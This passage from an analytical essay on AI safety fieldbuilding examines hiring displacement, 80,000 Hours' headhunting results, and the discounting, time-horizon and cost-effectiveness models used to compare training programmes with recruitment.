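In the exponential case, her expected advantage over the person she displaces is too small to justify these losses, and she would do more good by continuing to donate. With a heavy enough tail, the attempt can be worthwhile for her, but too many people would then make the same choice. In one version of the example, the field would do best with about 30,000 applicants, but over 400,000 people would find it worth applying. MacKinlay later revised these figures to about 11,600 and 178,000. All four numbers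 are far larger than the real field, and they only illustrate how private and public interests can diverge.

The two differ because Alice can apply for many jobs during her break, so each extra application costs her very little. MacKinlay calculates that she should keep applying as long as each application has an expected benefit of about $690 a year, and compares this with the $18,000 a year in donations that the field loses. That comparison exaggerates the problem because it assumes a very long break. In a six-month break, Alice would withhold at most $9,000 in donations.

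The model also assumes that displaced candidates do nothing useful afterwards. If many of them take other safety jobs, as in some of the vacancy chains above, one more applicant is worth more than the model implies. The model leaves out the time employers spend on extra applications, on the assumption that they stop reading once they have enough. That seems too generous for a field in which senior researchers often do the reading. The model also fixes the number of jobs, which excludes anyone who founds an organisation or persuades an employer to create a post.

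The model fits an open course better than it fits headhunting. A course that accepts most people adds applicants whose ability is largely unknown, much like the random newcomers in the model. A headhunter approaches someone because she has done similar work, so her chance of getting the job should be far higher than the average applicant's. A headhunted engineer can also keep her current job while she interviews. If the employer turns her down, she has lost a few hours and the field has lost none of her donations.

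### Displacement in a French trial

No one has measured displacement in AI safety, but economists have measured it among young graduates in France. The French government contracted private agencies to give job seekers intensive help finding work, and paid part of the fee only if a client got a contract of at least six months and kept the job. *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (Crepon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial of the programme in 235 local labour markets.

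An ordinary trial would have compared people who got help with people in the same town who didn't. Suppose 20% of job seekers in a town would find a stable job without the programme. With it, 21% of those who get help find one, but only 18.5% of the others do, because some of them lose out to those who got help. The trial would show a gap of 2.5 percentage points, although the programme raised the chances of those it helped by only 1 point and lowered the others' chances by 1.5.

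To detect this, Crepon and colleagues randomised twice. They first randomly set the share of eligible job seekers in each labour market who would be offered help at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Then they randomly chose which individuals would get the offer. This let them compare people who got no offer in a labour market with the programme to similar people in one without it. If the first group did worse, the programme had displaced them.

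*Job Placement and Displacement*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports that after eight months, people offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have long-term employment than others in the same areas. By twelve months the advantage had gone. Crepon and colleagues found that the early gains came partly at the expense of job seekers without help, particularly in weak labour markets and where educated people competed mainly with one another. They concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

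The trial exposes a weakness in the near-miss studies that evaluators have proposed for AI safety fellowships. Fellows and narrowly rejected applicants often want the same jobs. If a fellow gets a job that a near-miss would otherwise have got, the study counts the difference between them as a benefit of the fellowship, even if the number of people in the field hasn't changed. Randomising twice would fix this in principle, but it requires many separate labour markets. AI safety is closer to a single market, because its organisations recruit internationally from overlapping pools of candidates.

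The places in France where displacement was worst also resemble the market for junior AI safety research jobs, where many well-educated people with similar training apply for far fewer openings. A programme that mainly helps its fellows with CVs, references and introductions could easily move jobs from one good applicant to another, and so could a headhunter who passes on the names of people who were about to apply anyway.

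The parallel is much weaker for specialist posts. The French programme aimed to get people into work, so it achieved nothing overall when one graduate took another's place. An AI safety employer cares who does the job, so replacing one candidate with a much better one can still be valuable. Many headhunted candidates already have jobs, and some of the vacancies they fill had no suitable applicant. If a testing organisation has advertised for months without finding an engineer who can run its systems, hiring one displaces nobody there, though her old employer may lose out.

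## The record of headhunting for AI safety organisations

Headhunters should be able to help employers such as a testing organisation that has advertised for months without finding an engineer. Most of the public evidence on how often they succeed comes from one service, run by 80,000 Hours.

### Why 80,000 Hours stopped and restarted

80,000 Hours ran short trials of headhunting in 2017 and early 2018, and Peter McIntyre, an employee, began headhunting full-time in September 2018. 80,000 Hours reported that his intensive search for a head of research operations at the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford, found several promising candidates and led to a hire.

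In the first estimates of headhunting's impact, 80,000 Hours gave points to each career change it had helped to cause, with about 100 for a move into a promising job in one of its priority fields. Headhunting in the second half of 2018 earned 0.55 points per hour of staff time, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for that year's career advice. 80,000 Hours therefore expected headhunting to be at least as effective as career advice, but it had done only about five months of headhunting, which had led to one or two career changes.

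The comparison also came too early to be fair to career advice, which can take years to show results. By the end of 2018, the advice given between 2014 and 2016 had scored 1.0 to 1.3 points per hour. 80,000 Hours thought older advice scored higher mainly because people had had longer to act on it.

A later estimate put advice ahead of headhunting. Brenton Mayer, then interim chief executive, gave the figures in a comment on the *80,000 Hours two-year review* (2023). In 2018 and 2019, each full-time member of staff produced about 3.8 units through advice, 2.9 through the job board and 2.5 through headhunting, where a unit is roughly a year of work by a promising person at the peak of their career. Mayer said the figures were "not robust".

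80,000 Hours paused headhunting in January 2021. It says that early data had suggested headhunting was less cost-effective than advice, and that it thought it was running too many programmes for its size. The service had always been small, with two people working on it in April 2020, too few to cover even the most promising jobs. Later that year, 80,000 Hours merged headhunting with career advice because the two overlapped so much. During the pause, a small service continued to draw up shortlists for a few especially exciting jobs, according to *Expression of interest*, 80,000 Hours' advertisement for someone to lead the relaunch.

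80,000 Hours gives three reasons for restarting in 2023:

- It knew the careers of many more people.
- There were more valuable jobs to fill, particularly in AI safety, policy and security.
- It thought transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, was more likely to arrive soon, which favours programmes that pay off quickly.

None of these is a new measurement of how well headhunting works. The first two are good reasons to expect better results than in 2019, since a searcher who knows more people and can choose among more jobs should find more good matches. The third would favour headhunting over slower programmes even if searches hadn't improved.

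### How a search works

On average, 80,000 Hours sent about 14 names per search in 2023 and 31 in 2024. In late April 2025 it launched its automated service, which cut staff time per search from 2–5 hours to as little as five minutes. It delivered 100 lists that quarter, more than double its previous record of 47.

80,000 Hours wasn't sure the automated lists were as good as the old ones, and staff still sifted some of them by hand. According to its *Half-year update*, by the end of the year it had shifted its focus to searches by people with help from AI, because it thought a few excellent searches for top organisations were worth more than many good ones. It also expected this work to improve the automated tool.

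80,000 Hours' *Headhunting Associate / Specialist*, a job advertisement from 2026, describes the newer process:

1. The hiring manager describes the job, and an AI system searches a database of more than 16,000 people for possible candidates.
2. A headhunter talks to the manager for 15 to 30 minutes, reads the manager's comments on a first list, or does both.
3. The headhunter uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write and adjust a scoring guide for the job.
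4. The headhunter looks through the top 100 to 300 people, chooses the ones worth sending and adds anyone else who might fit.
5. The manager decides whom to contact.

A quick list takes five minutes, but the kind of search that 80,000 Hours now considers most valuable takes 2 to 5 hours, the same as before automation. The AI can search thousands of profiles far faster than a person could, which leaves the headhunter free to judge the best few hundred.

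### Hires up to 2025

In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reported 491 searches since the relaunch and 24 known hires in which the search had made some difference, or about one such hire for every 20 searches.

The true rate is probably higher, because many of the newest searches wouldn't have had time to lead to a hire. 80,000 Hours' yearly and quarterly figures add up to at most 374 searches by the end of June 2025, so the 491 probably includes some from that summer. There were at most 274 searches before April 2025, and if all 24 hires came from those, the rate would be about one in 11. 80,000 Hours may also not hear about every hire.

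80,000 Hours reports 15 hires in 2025 in which the employer wasn't otherwise considering the candidate and the candidate hadn't applied by another route. This is firmer evidence than most fieldbuilding programmes have, because a hiring manager can check who applied, while a graduate has to imagine what would have happened without the course.

80,000 Hours describes these 15 as people who took jobs that likely wouldn't have been filled otherwise, but the test doesn't show that. Suppose a manager already has three finalists for an engineering job but hires someone from the headhunter's list instead. She passes the test, because he had never heard of her and she hadn't applied. Without the list, though, he would probably have hired one of the finalists, so he gains only the difference between her and that finalist. She would also pass if none of the finalists could do the job, but then the search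 would have filled a post that might have stayed empty.

The test also doesn't account for where recruits came from, so an engineer who leaves a bank counts the same as one who leaves another safety organisation. 80,000 Hours could get much of the missing information by sending the manager a short email after each hire, asking where the recruit used to work and whether there was an acceptable second choice.

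### Growth in 2026

The number of searches has risen quickly:

| Period | Searches per quarter |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 25 on average |
| 2024 | 32 on average |
| April to June 2025 | 100 |
| January to March 2026 | About 124 |
| April to June 2026 | 187 |

The 187 searches were for 79 organisations. In a post advertising jobs at 80,000 Hours, De Santis reports that the service has helped place more than 40 people since 2025. The post gives no criterion for this count, so it may include people who wouldn't have passed the earlier test. 80,000 Hours ran at least 575 searches in that time, which makes about 7 placements per 100 searches, though some of the latest searches may still succeed.

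80,000 Hours' *Talent Database Lead*, another advertisement from 2026, estimates a one in six chance that the person hired was on the list sent to the manager. This is more than double the placement rate. Some people on the lists may have applied anyway, some searches probably end with no hire, and 80,000 Hours may not yet have heard how others ended.

According to the same advertisement, roughly half of the people hired were never in the database, and the share was closer to two thirds for the highest-priority searches. So if a sixth of all hires were on the list and half were in the database, headhunters picked out only about a third of the hires they could have found there. 80,000 Hours says it can miss people because it doesn't know enough about their experience, strengths or interests. Better records should help, but MATS's difficulty in ranking its best applicants suggests a limit to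 what anyone can tell from a profile.

Hiring managers contacted people on the lists more than 2,000 times that quarter, or about 11 times per search. This is better evidence of the lists' quality than the number of requests, since writing to 11 people takes a manager more effort than asking for a list. But most contacts don't lead to a hire. In late 2025, 80,000 Hours counted 647 "strong new leads", people whom a manager had contacted and hadn't known about before. Only a small fraction of them can have been hired, since 80,000 Hours knew of only about 40 placements over a year and a half.

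The main obstacle to growth has also changed. In mid-2025, 80,000 Hours could comfortably deliver 10 to 20 lists a week and was mainly short of suitable jobs. A year later, it had more requests than it could handle and called the breadth and quality of its candidate data its biggest constraint. It wants to find more candidates partly through fellowships and training programmes, so its headhunters will depend even more on fieldbuilders.

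### Taking staff from other useful organisations

Headhunters contact some people who are already doing valuable work. Luisa, who found candidates for 80,000 Hours, responded to this concern after people at IDinsight, a global development nonprofit, received emails about other jobs. She acknowledged that she sometimes approached staff at organisations with similar aims, and that an employer might spend a year training someone only to lose them. But she argued that 80,000 Hours could act as a "neutral-ish third party" because, unlike ordinary headhunters, it isn't paid for placements. She also said 80,000 Hours didn't endorse misleading people or pushing them harder than they would want.

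The lack of a fee removes one reason to move people unnecessarily, but 80,000 Hours still expects a new headhunter to have helped place several people within a year. That goal gives the headhunter some reason to prefer candidates who are easy to move, and people who already work in AI safety may be the easiest.

80,000 Hours' own hiring provoked a similar argument in the comments on Todd's *80,000 Hours Nov 2020 annual review* (2021). An anonymous commenter asked about an employee who had left an Oxford research institute to join 80,000 Hours, which had earlier listed her move to Oxford among its successes. The organisation had therefore helped to fill a job and then hired her away from it.

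Michelle Hutchinson of 80,000 Hours replied that she hated making things difficult for other organisations. She also worried that people used to taking career advice from 80,000 Hours might read a job approach as a considered judgement that they would do more good there. But she thought the decision should be the employee's. She had changed jobs this way herself, and wished someone had suggested her new role earlier.

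Gregory Lewis, another commenter, opposed any norm against approaching other organisations' staff. He argued that such norms hold down pay, keep people out of jobs that would suit them better and may break competition law. He added that an employer that turned down its best applicant for another organisation's sake would be failing its donors.

I find this persuasive as a case against no-poaching agreements, but it doesn't show that each move is good for the field. A third commenter assumed that recruits would weigh the harm to their old employer and leave only if the move did more good overall. But Lewis thinks it is perfectly acceptable to take a job where you expect to do less good because it pays 20% more. Such a move may leave the recruit better off and AI safety worse off. 80,000 Hours' published totals don't subtract what the old employer loses. For instance, if the old employer lost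 as much as the new one gained in a third of the 24 hires, only 16 would have added anything.

### Job boards and other recruiters

A job board takes less staff time than headhunting to match people with jobs, because nobody has to run a separate search for each employer. Over two years, 80,000 Hours more than halved the main staff time its board required while doubling clicks through to vacancies.

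80,000 Hours later surveyed 91 organisations about the board and learned of around 181 new placements. Among the 45 that gave usable answers, people who came through the board made up about 20.8% of the top candidates. The median satisfaction rating was 8 out of 10, the same as in 2024, although 80,000 Hours found that more weak candidates were coming through the board than before.

These results suggest that the board reaches good people, and 80,000 Hours knows of far more placements through it than through headhunting. But the evidence that the board made a difference is weaker. Someone who finds a vacancy there might easily have seen it on the employer's website or heard about it from a friend, whereas the 15 headhunted recruits from 2025 hadn't applied by any other route. 80,000 Hours' count of placements also includes fellowships such as MATS, so MATS could later count the same person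 among its own successes.

The board's 20.8% is a share of strong candidates, while the headhunters' one in six is a share of people hired, so the two shouldn't be compared directly. Managers may also ask for a search mainly when a job is hard to fill.

Several other organisations recruit for AI safety employers. Impact Ops looks for researchers, policy leads and operations staff, and says most strong candidates aren't actively looking for a job. If so, a job board will miss many of them. Constellation's *Talent Fellows / Contractors* advertises for people to review more than 10,000 applications and match the best candidates with safety organisations. Impact Ops has written about its first two years, but there is little public information about what such services achieve, and employers' in-house recruiters have little reason to publish their results.

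One newer service addresses a different problem. In *Solving the "Last-Mile" Hiring Bottleneck*, 10jwahl (2026) argues that many organisations already attract hundreds of applications through job boards but lack the time to screen them, so important jobs often stay open for months. The service offered one or two organisations a free trial of screening, technical vetting and help arranging interviews, partly to gather evidence that it works. Employers with this problem would gain much more from help reading the applications they already have than from a longer list of candidates.

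## How soon each route pays off

Filling a vacancy adds useful work almost at once, because an experienced engineer can start as soon as her notice period ends. A newcomer may need months or years of training before anyone can hire him, but he may then work in the field for decades. The newcomer often does more over a whole career. But if AI is likely to transform the world soon, work done in 2027 may matter much more than work done in 2037, so recruiting the engineer can have more impact. 80,000 Hours restarted its headhunting partly for this reason.

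You can account for timing in a comparison by discounting, so that each year's work counts for less than the previous year's, or by setting a horizon, a date after which work doesn't count.

### Discounting later work

At a discount rate of 20% a year, the first year of work counts in full, the second counts as 0.8 of a year, the third as 0.64, and so on. Ten years of work starting now therefore count as:

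1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹ ≈ 4.5 years

Ten years of work starting in three years' time count as about half of that (0.8³ = 0.51), or 2.3 years.

At this rate, the length of a career hardly matters. Forty years of work starting three years from now count as 2.6 years, only slightly more than ten years of work with the same start. No career can count for more than five years.

Discounting weakens the multiplier argument considerably. Without it, a year spent persuading a friend to switch careers breaks even if it raises the friend's chance of switching by about 3 percentage points. With discounting at 20% a year, the friend's 30 years of work, which start a year later, count as only 4, so the chance has to rise by 25 points.

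Discounting can also reverse the ranking of the two routes. Suppose a placement adds three years of work starting now, because the recruit then leaves and the employer is no better off than before. A course adds a newcomer who starts in three years and works for ten.

| Discount rate | Placement: 3 years starting now | Newcomer: 10 years starting in 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 4.7 |
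| 20% | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 30% | 2.2 | 1.1 |

The newcomer is worth more than three times as much as the placement without discounting, but only half as much at 30%.

### Working to a fixed horizon

Some people expect that after a certain date AI will do the research itself, or that it will be too late for more research to help. If that date is three years away, someone hired now can contribute up to three years of work before then. A newcomer who first trains for one year can contribute up to two, and one who trains for three years can contribute none.

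Under the discounting above, a one-year delay reduces a career's value by 20%, however long the career is. With a fixed horizon, the same delay reduces it by a third if three years remain and by a twentieth if twenty remain.

A student at the University of Pennsylvania used a fixed horizon in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, posted in 2026. The student assumed that safety careers end when artificial general intelligence arrives, around 2033, which leaves someone graduating in 2029 about 3.6 working years. Beginners also get less done. In the student's model they produce 30% of the field's average output in their first two years and 70% in the next two, so the whole career amounts to:

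2 × 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.7 ≈ 1.7 years of average work

An engineer who took a job at the end of 2026 and performed at the average level from the start would add about six years by the same date. The student later admitted that the forecast behind the 2033 date was from 2023, not January 2026 as the post had said, and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too. The calculation is therefore useful only as an example of the method, not as an estimate.

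Nobody knows the right date, so it makes sense to average over several. If the horizon is equally likely to be 3 or 20 years away, a job filled now yields up to 11.5 years of work on average. A newcomer who trains for one year yields up to 10.5, and a student who needs five years yields up to 7.5, although the student would contribute nothing if the horizon were 3 years away. Someone who is unsure about the date therefore has reason to consider slow routes, but might still favour fast ones if they think an extra year of work would matter more with a short horizon, when the field has had less time to prepare.

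The two methods are closely related. Discounting at 20% gives the same answer as assuming a one in five chance each year that further work stops mattering.

### The Center for AI Safety's model

The fullest attempt to quantify the value of fieldbuilding is a set of models that the Center for AI Safety, a research and fieldbuilding nonprofit, commissioned and published in July 2023. They measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time research (2,000 hours) done now by a machine learning scientist of average ability working at peak productivity. The research must be on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop people from fooling AI systems with specially designed inputs.

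For each participant, the model calculates:

scientist-equivalence × ability × the sum over 60 years of (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

It does this with and without the programme, multiplies the difference by the number of participants and divides by the cost. The main inputs are:

- **Type of researcher.** A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of one.
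- **Ability.** The average machine learning researcher scores 1.
- **Relevance.** Research on trojans, which are hidden flaws that someone has planted in an AI model, counts ten times as much as adversarial robustness.
- **Time.** Each year's delay reduces the value of research by 20%. People are also less productive early in their careers, and some leave AI.
- **Scale.** This covers the programme's cost, how many people it reaches and, for students, their chance of becoming researchers.

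The table combines the Center's estimates for professionals with estimates from *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*. NeurIPS is a leading machine learning conference.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
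| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| *Funding a scientist for one year* | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| *Funding a PhD student for five years* | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The rows in italics show direct funding, which the Center included for comparison. It didn't model headhunting. The nearest equivalent is funding a scientist, since in both cases an able person starts relevant work straight away. But the funder pays for the whole year's work, while a headhunter only has to find the person.

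### Which assumptions drive the results

The social event ranks first mainly because it cost about $15 per person. Its estimated benefit is roughly half a QARY per attendee, which is a lot for one evening. A commenter who read the code found this surprising and asked where the numbers for the event came from. A funder couldn't spend $1 million on about 190 such events and expect the same return from each. The Center itself said socials scale much less well than workshops or prizes.

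Relevance has an even larger effect. The Center assumed that after the prize, contestants would shift about 2% of their research to trojans. It acknowledged that results could differ by a factor of a thousand between two reasonable views of which topics matter and how much a programme changes what people work on.

Timing matters most for student programmes. Adjusting for productivity, leaving AI and discounting cut their estimates by a factor of 20 to 70, compared with about 14 for programmes aimed at professionals. Among the student programmes, the Atlas Fellowship's estimate fell the most because its participants were still at school, and the student group's fell the least because some of its members were already doing PhDs.

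The Center chose a discount rate of 20% a year, though it also considered 30% plausible, because young research fields often grow exponentially, so people who arrive early can shape what follows. At 20%, a year of research today is worth about six years of research eight years from now, roughly when a third-year undergraduate would finish a PhD. But some people think the most useful safety research will require more advanced AI models than exist today. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, a year of research today would be worth less than a quarter of a year of research eight years from now. With a strong enough preference for later research, undergraduate stipends become the best programme.

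The Center's main reason for discounting is weaker now than in 2023, because AI safety has grown a lot and one more person is less likely to shape its direction. Someone who uses a 20% discount rate today probably has to justify it by arguing that little time is left.

Critics also questioned the comparison with direct funding. One asked how a single scientist could do 84 years' worth of research in one year. The answer was that the model assumes a scientist ten times as able as average, working on a topic ten times as relevant, which gives 100 before small reductions for time and productivity. Another commenter couldn't find the tenfold ability assumption in the published code. If the scientist were of average ability, direct funding's figure of 170 would fall to 17, and every fieldbuilding programme in the table except Atlas would beat it.

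Someone else asked which inputs rested on evidence from the programmes, such as participant surveys, and which on the Center's own views. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* describes most of the assumptions as "first-pass guesses", which practitioners supplied after a moment's thought and the Center then adjusted. The organisers of Atlas were too busy to check the assumptions about their programme. The Center's own summer course came near the bottom of the table, so it didn't simply favour its own work.

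QARYs also leave out everything except research, so a fellowship that produced an excellent government adviser would score nothing for it.

QARYs can still be useful for rough checks. Holton's upper estimate of AI Safety Camp's cost was $30,000 per added researcher. If that researcher is average, works on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness and starts a long career in a year, the career counts as 4 QARYs. That comes to about 130 QARYs per $1 million, close to the student group's figure. If the researcher worked on trojans instead, it would be about 1,300.

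No updated version of the model appears to be public as of early December 2026. A commenter asked whether the Center still relied on it or had changed its programmes because of it, but the Center doesn't seem to have answered publicly.

### Bringing people in sooner

An attribution share gives a programme no credit for a graduate who would have entered the field six months later anyway. But the field has gained six months of that person's work. This benefit is called acceleration, and a programme can produce a lot of it while adding few people.

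MATS's main goal is acceleration, as Ryan Kidd said in his reply to the 2026 audit. This helps explain why MATS picks the strongest applicants even though many of them would probably enter the field without it. Six months of an exceptional researcher's time may be worth more than much more of someone else's.

The value of six months depends heavily on how much time is left:

| Assumption | One added person who starts now | Six months gained | Accelerations that equal one added person |
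|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year career, no discounting | 30 years | 0.5 years | 60 |
| 10-year career, discounted at 20% | 4.5 years | About 0.5 years | About 9 |
| Fixed horizon of three years | 3 years | 0.5 years | 6 |

A hypothetical programme has 100 graduates, of whom 20 entered the field because of it and another 60 would have entered anyway. If each of those 60 started six months earlier because of the programme, it gained 30 years of work from them. Over full 30-year careers, without discounting, the 20 added people contribute 600 years, so the earlier starts raise the total by only 5%. If only three years remain, the 20 contribute 60 years, and the earlier starts raise the total by half.

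The evidence on how much time programmes save comes mostly from participants. In MATS's 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* includes similar accounts. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, guesses that meeting people in Oxford who were already thinking about AI safety saved her about six months. Julian Hazell would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, but says a grant and a fellowship got him there much faster.

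How soon a route produces useful work depends on when people start that work, so the months they spend in training count too. Someone who becomes interested in AI safety six months early gains no time if they then wait for the same fellowship round they would have joined anyway. But a small head start can save more time than its own length if it lets someone join a round they would otherwise have missed.

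This date is fairly easy to observe. Thomas-Walters pointed out that a near-miss study could compare how long participants and rejected applicants took to get their first job in the field. Displacement would still be a problem, because a fellow who gets a job six months early may delay someone else who wanted that job.

Headhunters also speed up work. If a post would have stayed empty for another six months, filling it now gains half a year of work, even if the employer would eventually have found someone just as good.

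### Whether newcomers will be ready in time

People in the field disagree about how far short timelines should change fieldbuilding. One commenter under Bergal's post guessed that half of new entrants would never catch up with the best AI models at research. The commenter expects AI to outperform top human experts by about 2028 and would already cut back on early-stage outreach. The commenter also worries that newcomers will find it harder to learn, because experienced researchers gain little from working with someone who can't contribute.

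The evidence on automation gives this view some support. *Have we already lost* (2026) argues that AI is now progressing so fast that nobody can rule out almost complete automation of coding by 2028. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. That length was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

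At that rate, the length of the tasks models can do grows tenfold in a year. By the time a newcomer finishes a year of training, models could do tasks that take a skilled person almost seven working weeks. METR's best measurements cover mostly software tasks with answers that are easy to check, so they are weaker evidence of how well models can choose a research question or advise a minister. But they suggest that a course teaching people to write routine research code may be out of date before its students find jobs.

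Automation could also make each remaining person more productive. Suppose a researcher directing AI systems gets 50% more done each year than the year before, and there are three years left. Someone who starts now produces 1 + 1.5 + 2.25 = 4.75 units of work. A newcomer who trains for the first year produces 1.5 + 2.25 = 3.75 units, which is 79% as much, compared with 67% if productivity stays the same. This only helps newcomers who know enough to direct the systems well. The sceptical commenter expects people without much background in AI safety to lose even this job soon, because another AI system could manage the agents instead.

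Placements can also lose value as AI improves. An engineer hired today to maintain testing software may find that AI can do most of her job in two years. But her employer will have had two years of her work by then, while a newcomer who spent those years training would have contributed very little.

Bergal replied to the concern about timelines that, in her experience, many people, including some university students, start doing useful work less than a year after getting involved. She therefore thinks most fieldbuilding still looks very good even if little time is left. Her main exception is programmes for much younger people, such as high school students. The Center's model is consistent with this view and ranks Atlas last.

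A year is plausible for someone who already has the right skills. The software engineer who applied to MATS in September 2026 could be looking for a job about seven months later. But "many cases" isn't an average, and Bergal is more likely to hear about people who succeeded quickly than about those still trying. One of her examples took much longer. Someone gave Marius Hobbhahn a book about AI risk in his first week at university in 2015, and he began doing safety research on the side seven years later. He then founded Apollo Research within months of doing MATS in early 2023. Short timelines are therefore a reason to favour later stages of fieldbuilding over earlier ones, as well as a reason to favour headhunting.

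### When new money arrives

Another participant in the same discussion thinks fieldbuilding is especially valuable now because AI safety will soon have far more money. The participant argues that the field will then be short of good people and projects to fund, and that fieldbuilding produces both. Since programmes take time to set up, the participant thinks funders should start right away.

The money is expected to come from Anthropic's staff. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors*, the blogger jefftk (2025) predicted that they might give billions of dollars, which would make earlier donations much more valuable than later ones. People were then discussing a valuation of $300 billion for Anthropic, which has since gone public at $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that its seven founders have promised to give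 away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price. Giving 1% of that to AI safety in one year would roughly match what Coefficient Giving is on track to commit to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2026.

No one knows how much of the money will reach AI safety. Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have ties to effective altruism, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), but the movement also supports causes such as global health. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Someone who began training at the end of 2026 could be ready around the time employers get money for new posts.

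If employers suddenly have much more to spend, moving people between safety organisations will mostly move the vacancies from one employer to another. Headhunters would then do more good by recruiting from outside the field, and fieldbuilders by training people for whatever jobs the new money creates. But a year of training can't produce someone with ten years of management experience.

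## Which people the field is short of

Extra money leads to extra work only if employers can find people to hire, and some kinds of people are much harder to find than others. The binding constraint is the input whose shortage currently limits the field's output, which could be senior mentors, junior researchers or funding. Adding more of anything else increases output only slightly until that shortage eases.

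Suppose AI safety has 100 senior researchers, and each can supervise four juniors. A junior with a supervisor does 1 unit of work a year, and a junior without one can't get a job. Each senior also does 2 units of their own research. A research manager does no research but can supervise eight juniors. The value of one more person then depends on how many juniors want to work in the field:

| One more | Units added if 300 juniors want jobs | Units added if 600 juniors want jobs |
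|---|---|---|
| Junior researcher | 1 | 0 |
| Senior researcher | 2 | 6 |
| Research manager | 0 | 8 |

With 300 juniors, some supervisors can take on more, so training newcomers is worthwhile. With 600, a third have no supervisor, and a manager adds more than anyone else. Moving a senior researcher from one safety organisation to another adds nothing in either case, unless the new job suits her better. Real employers are more flexible, since a supervisor can usually take on a fifth junior and a very good newcomer can replace a weaker one.

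### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what we know about shortages in 2026 comes from three accounts. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviews the posts and documents on hiring that she could find from roughly the previous three years, and adds five interviews with senior operations staff. John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Kairos and Constellation drew on their own hiring, two years of running training programmes, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders.

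All three accounts have limits. Żurek had been around AI safety for only four months and warns that much of the published material comes from a few prolific sources, particularly MATS and grantmakers at Coefficient Giving. MATS Research calls its report a synthesis of impressions and did fewer interviews about governance than about technical work. Kairos and Constellation published their account to announce a new programme for the people they say are scarce.

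The accounts also overlap, because Żurek relies on the MATS interviews and had a place on Constellation's Astra Fellowship. Agreement among all three is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from three separate studies. They are most useful for showing what employers believe about their own hiring.

### Junior researchers

The field is probably least short of junior technical researchers. Kairos and Constellation estimate that more than 20 programmes will produce 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows in 2026, while about seven programmes for other kinds of work will produce about 300 fellows.

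In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd of MATS estimated that the number of researchers in the field was growing by about 25% a year. If there are 1,000 researchers, that means 250 new jobs a year, or about nine fellows for each job, compared with three fellows for each job if there are 3,000. The real competition is less severe, because people leaving the field also create vacancies and some people do several fellowships. Hiring may also have sped up since Kidd wrote. But at 25% a year, the field would be six times as large after eight years, well short of the 10- to 100-fold growth Kidd had in mind.

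The fellowships themselves are very competitive. Żurek found that many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Pivotal Research accepts about 3% of applicants to its research fellowship. MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, according to Kidd.

These rates make the field look harder to enter than it is, because people apply to several programmes. Suppose 15,000 people each apply to five fellowships and 2,250 of them get a place. Each fellowship accepts 3% of its applicants, but 15% of the people get in somewhere.

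Many fellowships also take fewer people than they have room for, so funding more places wouldn't necessarily produce more fellows.

In the MATS Research interviews, technical organisations hiring juniors strongly preferred "iterators", who can quickly run experiments within an established line of research. But they wanted iterators who needed little supervision, and they expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI takes it over. Some had already found that senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than juniors did, because juniors tended to accept badly designed code.

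Cybersecurity employers also seem to be shifting toward senior hires. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) reports that senior roles in the G7 countries grew by 65% while junior roles grew by 5.9%. Cybersecurity is a different labour market, but AI safety employers recruit from it.

For this group, another general course looks less useful than better sorting of existing applicants. Żurek suggests that programmes invite one another's near-miss applicants straight to interviews, and tell rejected applicants if they were good enough but there wasn't room. Both would take very little time or money. The evidence of a surplus is fairly good, since application numbers support what employers say. The forecast about automation is only opinion, although AI's recent progress makes it plausible.

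More applicants can also make selection harder. One commenter on Kidd's post argued that people who want a place badly enough learn to imitate good candidates, which makes every signal of quality less reliable. Kidd replied that mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements had all improved as MATS grew. His reply doesn't fully address the commenter's concern that newer fellows might be better at machine learning but understand the risks from AI less well.

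### Senior researchers and research managers

The main finding of the MATS Research interviews is a shortage of supervisors. A senior researcher can supervise only so many people well, so an organisation with plenty of money may still be unable to take on juniors.

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, described the same problem to Business Insider. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, METR can raise the money it needs and wants to be many times larger, but can't find enough people. It had 35 staff and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. If a nonprofit can't fill its posts at those salaries, the people it wants must be very rare, or its standards very high.

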